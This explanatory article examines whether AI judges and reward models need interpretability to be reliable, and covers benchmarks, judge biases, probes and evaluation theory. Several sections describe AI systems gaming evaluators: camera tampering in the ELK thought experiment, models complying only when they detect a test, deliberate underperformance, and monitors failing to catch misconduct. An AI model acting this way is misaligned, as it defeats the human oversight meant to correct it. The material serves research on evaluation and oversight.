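# Do reliable AI judges require knowledge of how models work inside?

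## What is an AI judge, and what counts as knowing a model's internals?

An AI judge is a model that scores, compares or labels the outputs of another model. Nearly all current judges, and most of the models they judge, are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use AI judges because many chatbot requests have no answer key. No simple program can check a travel blog post or a piece of medical advice, and human graders are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic study of the method, which they called LLM-as-a-judge. They reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

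A figure like that comes entirely from outside the model, by collecting verdicts, comparing them with human ones, and tallying the results. People disagree about whether such testing is enough to make a judge reliable, or whether someone also has to know how language models compute their outputs and where they are inherently limited. A demand to "understand the model" can refer to the judge, which is itself a model, or to the model it judges.

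### Three common kinds of judge

The simplest judge is an off-the-shelf language model given written instructions but no training for the task. It receives a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that this method scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ranking 10 models takes 45 pairings per question, and ranking 100 takes 4,950.

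A judge can also score one answer at a time. In the loosest version, the prompt just asks for a number. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requests step-by-step reasoning and then an integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A rubric replaces this overall impression with a list of specific criteria. Each rubric item in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, consists of a criterion, a point value that may be negative, and a mark for whether the answer met the criterion, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries against criteria from physicians, with a separate request for each criterion. There were 41,180 criteria in total, a median of 12 per summary. About 70% described content that should appear, and the rest described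 content that should not.

In both formats, the prompt can include a reference answer, which helps on factual questions that the judge might otherwise get wrong. According to Zheng and colleagues, single scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

A reward model is a judge that engineers train to give a single number, to use as a training signal. They start from an ordinary language model and replace its last step, which chooses the next word, with a much simpler calculation. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) gives the formula as r(x, y) = h · w. Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, h is the list of numbers the model has computed by the end of the text, and w is a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the reward, r.

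The training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected", labelled by people or by another model. A standard formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two rewards into a probability that the first answer is the better one:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 differ by 1.5, which gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 82% of being the chosen one. Training adjusts the reward model to make the chosen answers in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the chosen answer, which is 0.20 if that answer got the 82% and 1.70 if the other answer did. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, so a reward of 2.0 has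 no meaning on its own.

Reward models also differ from pairwise judges in that they score each answer independently and the higher score wins, as *JudgeBench* (2024) explains. The order of the answers therefore cannot affect the result.

These types now overlap. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes prompted judges and single-number reward models from "generative" reward models, which are trained to judge but write out an assessment, sometimes against a rubric, before stating a preference. Researchers also compare the types on the same tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly asked judges to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. A trained reward model with only 8 billion weights scored 84.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable general model prompted to judge, scored 79.5.

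### One comparison, from prompt to verdict

In one example, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers and to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. They told it not to let the order or length of the answers affect its decision. GPT-4 was to begin with a short comparison and end with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie.

The question was how much Benjamin pays for five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. Assistant A had answered $115 and assistant B $295. GPT-4's output began with a statement that B was correct. It then calculated the three subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 instead of $280, and ended with B as the final choice.

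The three amounts come to $280, so both answers were wrong. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question by itself, it answered $280. They concluded that the answers in the prompt had misled it. That is plausible, but GPT-4's written explanation cannot confirm it, because the explanation presents $295 as the result of an addition. A current model would probably get this sum right, but prompted judges still work through the same stages. The model still generates the explanation along with the verdict, and the explanation may not describe how the model reached that verdict.

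### Where the verdicts go

On benchmarks, a judge's verdicts replace an answer key. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built, has 80 two-part questions on subjects from roleplay to coding, and the chatbot whose answers the judge prefers is rated better.

In training, the judge's verdicts change the model being judged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known method, the model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and for best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates several answers and delivers only the highest-scoring one. Judges can give far more verdicts than people could check. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran training for up to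 1,200 steps with batches of 1,024, so the judge could give over a million verdicts in one run.

In monitoring, the judge looks for misconduct. OpenAI has a model review the sessions of its internal coding agents, which write and run code with some independence. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the reviewer is built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and after each session it examines the agents' reasoning and tool use and sends suspicious cases to people. Errors here have different consequences than on a leaderboard, because a case the judge misses may never reach a person.

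### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all the judges and judged models in this field are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

Each layer has two sorts of components. Attention heads move information between tokens: for each token, a head computes how relevant every earlier token is and brings in information from them in proportion. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each token's vector separately. Both add their result to the vector that came in, so that for each token there is a running sum:

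vector after the layer = vector before + what attention adds + what the MLP adds

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Since the components only add to it, researchers can look at the sum halfway through the layers, or remove one component's contribution and let the rest of the computation continue. Most methods for studying transformers rely on this.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a large matrix, the unembedding, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. It converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. For example, if a judge is about to write its verdict and the letters A, B and C score 1, 2 and −2, while all other tokens score too low to matter, the probabilities are roughly 27%, 72% and 1%. The model selects a token, appends it to the text, and runs the whole computation again for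 the next one. It processes text strictly from left to right, so the vectors for answer A in a pairwise prompt contain nothing about answer B, which comes later.

A reward model works the same way as an ordinary language model until the last step, where it computes a single number from the last token's vector instead of a probability for each possible next word.

A model's internals are its architecture, weights and activations. The weights are the numbers fixed by training, and the activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input. People sometimes also count the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, but that is output, however revealing it may be. The final probabilities are output too, and a provider can share them without exposing any layer. These probabilities are still useful. Liu and colleagues had judges score answers from 0 to 9 and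 took the average weighted by probability instead of the single most likely digit. A judge that gives 60% to a score of 7, 30% to 8 and 10% to 6 then returns 7.2, and training can pick up differences that would be lost in whole-number scores.

### Behavioural, architectural and mechanistic knowledge

Knowledge about a model can take three forms. Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, illustrates all three.

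Behavioural knowledge is knowledge of how often a model errs, and on what. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders and got a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. A designer can correct for this without knowing why order affects the verdict, by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only when the same answer wins both times.

Architectural knowledge is knowledge of what a model's design and training make hard for it to do. Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias came from the training data or from the left-to-right design of transformers, but left the question to later work. As this case suggests, architectural knowledge often starts as a hypothesis. It can point testers to a weakness before anyone has observed it, but they still have to check whether the model has it.

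Mechanistic knowledge is knowledge of which activations and components produce a given output. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) located a small set of attention heads in judges with public weights. Switching these heads off reduced position bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Mechanistic knowledge therefore makes it possible to reduce a bias by editing the judge itself, an option that behavioural testing does not offer.

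The three kinds describe what someone knows, not necessarily how they found it out. Malik and colleagues, for example, report that a reward model can work markedly worse in RLHF if it was not built from the same base model as the model being trained. This fact concerns the models' origins, but the researchers found it by training models and measuring the results, without examining any model's internals.

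Mechanistic claims also vary in strength. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three that are easy to confuse. The first is that some information, such as which answer people would prefer, can be decoded from a judge's activations. The second is that changing those activations can change the verdict. The third is that the judge actually used that information to reach its verdict. Their experiments support the first two claims but leave the third open.

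It matters, too, who has the knowledge and whose internals it concerns. The four combinations lead to quite different projects:

| | Internals of the judge | Internals of the judged model |
|---|---|---|
| **The designer has the knowledge** | An engineer finds the heads behind a bias and switches them off | An engineer learns how the judged model produces false statements and writes test questions to match |
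| **The judge has the knowledge** | The judge's prompt includes a measurement of its own activations | The judge sees the answer together with a measurement of the activations behind it |

In the bottom row, "knowledge" can mean textbook facts about transformers from the judge's training data, a warning in its prompt about typical errors, or actual readings from a network. A model can't necessarily report on its activations just because it runs on them. In the top row, the practical limit is access. Anyone can test GPT-4.1 as a judge over the internet, but only its developer can look at its activations, so published work on the insides of judges deals almost entirely with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

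### Tools for reading and editing activations

Some tools read a model's activations without changing the model. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from those activations, such as whether a verdict is wrong. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

The logit lens takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the model's own final step to it, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a provisional answer, which can change from layer to layer. For example, a judge may lean towards A at layer 20 and B at layer 40. A variant, the tuned lens, first applies a small trained correction, because middle layers may encode information in a somewhat different form from the last layer.

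A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers name a direction, for example "legal language" or "flattery", after looking at the texts that activate it. The rebuilt activations are never exact, and the names are human interpretations that can be wrong.

The other tools intervene in the model's computation. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs that usually differ in only one respect, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used prompts that match in length but call for opposite ratings, and measured how far patching moved the judge's average rating.

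Ablation means setting a component's output to zero or deleting one direction from the residual stream. Almost any large ablation does damage, so a careful experiment compares it with ablating an equally large random set of components, as Feldhus and colleagues did. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, at an adjustable strength, to see how the output changes. Researchers use experiments like these to look for circuits, which are small sets of components that each causally account for one behaviour.

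Studies of probes and other detectors often report their results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, a detector of wrong verdicts might give three wrong verdicts suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four correct verdicts scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong verdict has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one wrong and one correct verdict (the 0.7 outranks both the 0.6 and the 0.4), so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

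AUROC does not reflect how rare the positive cases are, and that rarity matters a good deal in monitoring. A detector that catches 90% of bad sessions and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless ones would have a high AUROC. But if one session in a thousand is bad, then among 100,000 sessions it would catch 90 of the 100 bad ones and also flag 9,990 harmless ones.

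## What is the argument that evaluators must understand the models they evaluate?

Agreement rates and AUROCs come from cases that someone has already labelled. The main argument for studying internals concerns the other cases, which nobody has labelled or which human graders would label wrongly. It runs as follows:

1. A verdict can depend only on differences that the evaluator can detect.
2. Two models can produce the same outputs for different reasons.
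3. The tests may leave out the inputs on which those reasons would lead to different outputs.
4. Outputs alone therefore cannot show which of the two models one has, so the evaluator needs to understand what happens inside.

The argument concerns the internals of the model being evaluated, which is the judged model when the evaluator is an AI judge, and the judge itself when the evaluator is a person testing it. Most of the people who developed the argument were worried about powerful AI systems in general, not benchmark judges, but it applies to judges unchanged.

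### What a judge can tell apart

Mahran (2026) formalizes the claim about detectable differences in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. This is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it, but the proofs of its main results are short enough for a reader to check.

The theory sorts all possible inputs into groups that the evaluator cannot tell apart, and these groups form the evaluator's partition. If P(s) is what the evaluator perceives when it receives input s, then s and s′ share a group exactly when P(s) = P(s′). The theory assumes that everything the evaluator does with an input depends only on what it perceives, so any verdict has the form g(P(s)) for some rule g. Two inputs in the same group therefore get the same verdict. This is Lemma 4 of the preprint, and it also holds for a score, a monitor's warning or a model's report about itself.

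An example adapted from Mahran needs only four inputs. A judge grades solutions to a maths question whose answer is 8, and should give full marks only to those with sound reasoning and the right answer. The judge checks the final answer first and, only if it is wrong, reads the reasoning to decide on partial credit.

| Solution | Reasoning | Final answer | What the judge perceives |
|---|---|---|---|
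| s₁ | sound | 8 | 8 |
| s₂ | flawed | 8 | 8 |
| s₃ | sound, with a copying slip at the end | 3 | 3, sound |
| s₄ | flawed | 3 | 3, flawed |

The judge's partition is {s₁, s₂}, {s₃}, {s₄}, so the judge gives full marks to both s₁ and s₂ or to neither, and either way one verdict is wrong. Taking a majority vote over ten runs would not help, nor would a longer rubric that keeps the same order of checking.

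Suppose the judge tests how well another model can tell solutions apart. It sends the model a solution and accepts any reply that the judge cannot tell apart from the one it sent. A model that distinguishes all four solutions can pass by replying to s₁ and s₂ with s₁, to s₃ with s₃ and to s₄ with s₄. A model that cannot tell s₁ from s₂ can give the same replies, so it can pass too. But a model that ignores the reasoning has to give s₃ and s₄ the same reply. The judge accepts no single reply for both, so the model fails on at least one of them.

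Mahran proves this in general and calls it a one-sided bound. If the judge tries every input, a pass shows that the model separates at least the inputs that the judge separates, but the model may separate many more. Random replies weaken the guarantee only slightly. The model that ignores the reasoning does best by answering s₃ half the time and s₄ half the time, which gives it a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of passing one round and about a one in a thousand chance of passing five.

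The missing upper limit matters most when a test finds that a model lacks some dangerous ability. If a model can make every distinction its evaluator can, it could in principle behave exactly as a less capable model would, and no test of its behaviour would then tell the two apart. Mahran concludes that a safety argument based only on behaviour has to assume that the model is cooperating. The proof shows that such behaviour is possible, but not that any particular model could work out how to do it or would try.

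The lemma is less informative about actual judges than it seems, because the theory counts copying as perception. A language model that can repeat its prompt word for word distinguishes every prompt from every other, so its partition is as fine as possible. Mahran accepts this and attributes such a system's wrong answers to a lack of competence. A real judge that gave s₂ full marks could probably have quoted the flawed step if asked. For such a judge, the lemma is useful only when applied to the narrower set of differences that affect the verdict. Testers can find some of the judge's limits from outside by submitting pairs like s₁ and s₂ and checking whether the verdict changes.

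The remedy does not have to involve the model's internals either. A second judge that reads only the reasoning has the partition {s₁, s₃}, {s₂, s₄}, and together the two judges can tell all four solutions apart. By the preprint's criterion, an additional judge adds something exactly when it separates a pair of solutions that the existing judges all confuse, so a copy of an existing judge adds nothing.

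### Same answers, different causes

The best-known example of identical outputs with different causes is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage looks good. The footage can look good because the diamond is safe or because the plan involves tampering with the camera.

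To predict the footage correctly in such a case, the predictor has to take the tampering into account somewhere in its computation. The researchers would therefore like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They add a "reporter", a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation, and train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the right answer. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

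- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as the answer.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares a human simulator with a direct translator on two situations with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. When asked whether the diamond is on its pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both situations, while the direct translator answers yes only in the first. On the simple situations used in training, however, the two give identical answers, so training does not favour the direct translator. If the people labelling the data make even one mistake, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces the mistake.

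The reporter already has access to the predictor's internals, since it takes them as input, but access alone does not solve the problem. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

The same thing can happen to an AI judge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 training examples, all correctly. A judge that has learned to find bugs and a judge that has learned to predict the engineer's labels both score 1,000 out of 1,000. Then, on 50 programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first judge rejects all 50 and the second accepts all 50. Scored against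 the engineer's labels, the judge that missed every bug gets 50 out of 50 and the judge that found them all gets zero.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such cases. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability of being true. They call a model robustly capable if it does as well as possible on its training objective under every change in its environment. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable model simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator, provided that the training method does not favor some models over others that are equally capable on the training data.

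The result about learnable mistakes is the more worrying one for reward models. If human graders regularly prefer longer answers regardless of accuracy, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly must also score longer answers higher. But no real model is robustly capable in this strict sense, so the theorem describes what better and better training on flawed labels would lead to rather than how today's judges behave.

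The theorem about perfect training labels leaves more room for hope. It shows that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest model, but it does not establish how likely one is. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural solution, but said it was not obvious which reporter training would find.

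A difference in what causes two judges' verdicts also matters only if it leads to different verdicts in some cases. If two code judges gave the same verdict on every program anyone would ever submit, someone who only wanted the verdicts would have no reason to care which judge had learned to find bugs. The argument therefore depends heavily on how judges behave in cases the test doesn't cover.

### Cases that the tests leave out

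*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a theorem about those cases. It concerns alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. The theorem assumes that an evaluator observes a model in only a finite set of situations, that the model may respond to cues that distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that at least two possible models behave identically in all the tested situations but differently elsewhere. The evaluator therefore cannot tell those two models apart from any result of the test. Passing narrows the possibilities to a set of models that all behave well in the test, which Santos-Grueiro calls the indistinguishability set.

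The proof is short because the assumption about the two models already contains most of the conclusion. Software engineers have long known the same limit, since testing a program cannot establish with certainty what happens on paths the tests never ran. The theorem adds the possibility that a model's behaviour depends on the test itself. In that case, more tests of the same kind do not help, because they all carry the same cues.

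Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Visible guardrails mark the safe path in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in actual use. One imagined agent avoids lava everywhere. Another depends on the guardrails and gets lost without them. A third follows the safe path when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut through the lava to save steps. All three agents pass the test. In an experiment with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary fine-tuning was enough to make the model comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and less reliably when the signal was only implicit. This shows that models whose compliance depends on signs of evaluation can exist, but not how often they arise by accident.

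The paper also has a formula that suggests a remedy. Let I be the amount of information that a model's input carries about whether it is in a test or in ordinary use, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The probability of any action can then differ between tests and use by at most

√(2 × I).

If I is 0.005, the difference is at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. So a designer can limit the problem without examining the model's internals, by making tests look like ordinary use. But ten percentage points is a lot for a monitor meant to catch rare misconduct. The formula guarantees a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points only if I is at most 0.0000005, and nobody knows how to measure cues that faint in long conversations.

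The claim about missing cases therefore applies to every test, but it matters more for some judges than for others. If the test cases are a random sample of actual use and are labelled correctly, we can use ordinary statistics to put an upper limit on the judge's error rate without knowing how it works inside. A judge that scores travel blog posts for a benchmark may come close to meeting both conditions. A reward model fails the first because training keeps changing the answers it has to score. A code judge fails the second if its users submit bugs that no labeller can see, and a larger random sample would only repeat the labeller's errors.

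### From "outputs are not enough" to "look inside"

In 2023, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed that evaluators should not only test a finished model's behaviour but also assess whether its developers understand what kind of model they have and why training produced it.

In a follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, he limited the claim. He separated capability evaluations, which ask whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which ask whether it would try. He then listed what would have to be true for each type of evaluation to be trustworthy:

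| Type of evaluation | What has to be true | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model as it is | The model does not game the test | Capabilities or alignment |
| Train the model on the task by trial and reward, then test it | The model does not hold back the successful attempts that training would reward | Mainly capabilities |
| Train the model on worked examples of the same kind as the test items, then test it | The model does not interfere with its own training | Capabilities |
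| Assess how well the developers understand the model | "???" | Possibly alignment |

Training a model on worked examples makes it hard for the model to hide an ability during a test. If it can do a task but has been failing on purpose, training penalises the failures until they stop. Hubinger thought a model would find this very difficult to prevent, so he expected such tests to stay reliable until models were well beyond human ability. Alignment has no equivalent test, because training a model to behave well on a set of examples gives little evidence about how it would have behaved without that training.

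The question marks are Hubinger's own. He wrote that nobody yet had a reliable way to assess how well developers understand a model, and called this a critical open problem. This is a serious gap in the proposal, because regulators or customers cannot require a developer to demonstrate understanding if there is no agreed way to tell a real explanation from a plausible story.

Hubinger's distinction between what a model can do and what it does by default is also useful for judges. To find out whether a judge can recognise a faulty proof, a designer can train it on labelled proofs and test it on others. Hubinger's argument requires more than behavioural evidence only when the question is whether the judge, by default, reports the faults it recognises, including those in answers written by a copy of itself.

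### Validity and response processes

Psychologists faced a similar question long before AI judges existed. They use people's test answers to draw conclusions about something they cannot observe directly, such as reading ability. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results.

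By this definition, a judge can agree with human ratings and still not be valid. Suppose the more accurate answers in a dataset are also the longer ones. A judge that scores answers only by length will then agree well with human ratings of accuracy, even though accuracy has no effect on its scores.

The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a reference work from three American professional associations, lists five kinds of evidence for validity. One kind concerns response processes, meaning how test-takers reach their answers. For example, a pupil may pass a reading test by matching words in the question to words in the text. For an AI judge, the response process is the computation that leads from the answer being judged to the verdict. This gives designers a reason to study the judge's internals, separate from any concern about the model it judges.

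The *Standards* treats response processes as one kind of evidence among several, so it does not make studying a judge's internal workings compulsory. Designers can also investigate what causes a judge's scores without looking inside it. They can pad an accurate answer with empty sentences, or insert an error without changing the length, and see which change affects the score. This shows whether accuracy affects the verdict on the answers they tested. Knowing the mechanism would help them predict whether the effect carries over to other answers.

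### Trusting instruments and experts

People often rely on instruments they do not understand. They used mercury thermometers for more than a century before physicists could explain temperature as the motion of molecules. They checked the readings against melting ice and boiling water, compared one thermometer with another, and got reliable measurements. Those thermometers were already valid by the definition of Borsboom and colleagues, because temperature caused the mercury to rise and the definition does not require anyone to be able to explain that causal link. An AI judge could likewise be valid without anyone understanding how it works.

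A defender of the argument can answer that thermometers are unusually easy to test. A thermometer responds to one quantity, behaves much the same at nearby temperatures, and cannot react to being tested. Language models differ in all three ways. A small change in wording can alter a verdict, and the lava example shows how cues in a test can affect behaviour.

Human experts are a better comparison, because they are complicated and they know when they are taking an exam. Hospitals trust radiologists without knowing what happens in their neurons. They rely on training, track records and second opinions, and missed tumours are usually discovered later. This is strong evidence that people can manage a complex judge without knowing how it works inside, at least where its mistakes eventually become visible. In the code example, mistakes may stay hidden, because the judge that predicts the engineer's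 opinion would build up an excellent track record as long as the engineer did the scoring.

### Looking inside has limits too

Evaluators with internal access still face the problem of finite resolution, because a probe can give the same reading for different activations. Suppose a model's activations are (2, 0) for a sound solution and (2, 5) for a flawed one, and a probe reads only the first number. The probe returns 2 both times, although the model may act on the difference. Actual activations contain thousands of numbers, which a typical probe reduces to one. Mahran states the general rule that if a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model's representations of them must differ, but if the readings are the same, the representations may or may not differ. Matching readings therefore prove that there is no difference only if the probe preserves all the information in the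 activations it reads.

Even a perfect reading would still need interpreting. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to ensure that training produces the direct translator, and received 197 proposals. One group of proposals involved recognising the human simulator by its internal structure, for example by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behaviour. The organisation answered that a more complicated simulator could do the same job with its workings disguised beyond recognition, and still be simpler than a direct translator. These are imagined worst cases, and the organisation was looking for a method that would work in all of them.

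Results on real models have been more encouraging. Mallen and Belrose trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, an experiment that *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reproduces. A probe trained only on prompts without the name could still recover the correct answers from the models' activations on prompts with it. However, the probe was easy to check because the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers. For alignment in general, Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment and not to a superficial rule of thumb or a habit that holds only in tests.

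### Is understanding the only way?

If outputs are not enough, an evaluator needs other evidence, but that evidence doesn't have to come from the model's internals. Mahran considers an evaluator that receives information through several channels, such as a model's answer, its written reasoning, a probe and a system log. If the model can manipulate one channel, the others remain accurate, and the evaluator checks that all the channels are consistent, then the model can mislead the evaluator only about differences that every other channel misses. A probe is valuable to the extent that the model cannot shape the activations the probe reads, but a log that the model cannot write to has the same advantage. For the code judge, running the program may reveal a bug that neither the engineer nor a probe would find.

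Some researchers hope to solve the problem through training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes showing a model many levels of oversight during training, from poor to good, then asking it after deployment to answer as it would under an ideal evaluator. The method uses knowledge inside the model without anyone having to locate it. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so its success again depends on how the model behaves outside the cases it has seen.

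How much understanding an evaluator needs also depends on the certainty required. The theorems of Friedl and colleagues and Santos-Grueiro concern what behaviour can guarantee, and few leaderboard users need a guarantee. They can accept a judge that errs at a known rate, provided its errors do not favour one model over another. A developer who relies on a monitor to catch deliberate misconduct has a harder problem, because the monitored model may recognise tests, its worst actions may be rare, and it may be able to mislead the people who provide the labels. The argument for evidence from inside the model is strongest here, but the developer would also have to show that the probe or explanation works on misconduct that nobody planted.

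## How far can behavioural testing make a judge reliable?

Most AI judges score benchmark answers or mark responses against a rubric, which is easier than catching deliberate misconduct. Designers have found many errors in such judges, and corrected some of them, using only prompts, verdicts and human labels. This record is the best evidence for the view that nobody needs to know how a judge works inside. For that view to be right, behavioural testing must find the errors that matter, though not every error, with the resources designers have.

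### The main biases and their remedies

Researchers discovered the best-known biases by changing something that should not affect the verdict and checking whether the verdict changed.

| Bias | The judge favours an answer because... | Test from outside | Common remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position bias | of its place in the prompt | Swap the two answers | Run both orders, or score each answer separately |
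| Length bias | it is longer | Pad an answer with empty sentences | Adjust scores for length |
| Self-preference | the judge itself wrote it | Compare with equally good answers by other models | Use another judge, or several |
| Authority bias | it cites an impressive source, perhaps an invented one | Add a fake citation | Remove citations, or check them |

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge not to be biased. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a prompt that also tells the judge to ignore the assistants' names and be as objective as possible. Such instructions are not enough. Zheng and colleagues gave one to GPT-4, and its verdicts on similar answers still often changed when the answers were reordered.

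Judging each pair of answers in both orders and counting only consistent wins works better. This doubles the number of judgements and leaves many close comparisons undecided, but no answer can win because of its position alone.

However, swapping does not address other biases, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would still pass the swap test. Consistency in general is weak evidence of accuracy. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of human raters. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites evidence that judges can also be too consistent, ignoring edits that ought to change the verdict.

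Narrow rubrics are meant to leave less room for irrelevant impressions. It's easier to decide whether an answer mentions a drug interaction than whether it is "good". But a judge may not follow the criteria it is given. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. They had four judges compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. Then they looked for a formula to predict the overall verdict from the five scores.

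The best formula left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it left 71% unexplained when the model reasoned before answering and about 90% when it did not. The five criteria also barely differed in practice, since most pairs had correlations above 0.93. Models whose answers a judge rated as more correct were nearly always rated as more stylish too.

The benchmark's final ranking hides these problems because it reduces all the verdicts to one rating per model, as in chess. Suppose model A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. The three models receive equal ratings, so the leaderboard doesn't show that the judge's preferences were circular.

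Feuer and colleagues' evidence does not quite establish their conclusion that such rankings can be largely noise. They had asked the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the request at hand, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would not fit one formula, because it would weight correctness heavily for a proof and style heavily for a poem. Random errors in single verdicts can also cancel out over 500 requests, and the judges were fairly weak by current standards. The experiment does show that putting a rubric in the prompt does not guarantee that the verdict depends on it, and the researchers found this out without looking inside any model.

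### How much do judges favour their own answers?

Research on self-preference shows what a better behavioural test can do. Early studies counted how often a judge voted for its own answer, but a strong model's answer may deserve to win most of the time. Later studies looked only at cases in which the judge's own answer was worse, such as a wrong solution to a maths problem. A vote for that answer seemed to show favouritism.

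Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, proposed a duller explanation. A model that got a problem wrong is probably bad at telling which of two solutions is right, so it may vote for a wrong solution no matter who wrote it. To separate the two explanations, they found other models' wrong answers to the same questions. The judge then compared one of these, instead of its own wrong answer, with the same better answer. They defined self-preference as the difference:

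self-preference = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer

On a set of maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.6% and other models' wrong answers 35.7%. Without the second figure, the first would look like a strong bias towards its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model from Alibaba, gave its own wrong answers 54.1% and other models' 34.1%, a self-preference of 20 points, though this result is based on only 20 questions.

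Over 37,448 comparisons, the judges' uncertainty about hard questions explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. Researchers had overestimated the bias for years, and using a control group corrected the error. Roytburg and colleagues needed only the judges' outputs, which were their votes and the probabilities attached to them.

The remaining 10.4% is an average over judges that varied widely. Several showed no self-preference, while larger models tended to keep more of it. On open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answers were worse, so the control is only as accurate as their verdicts.

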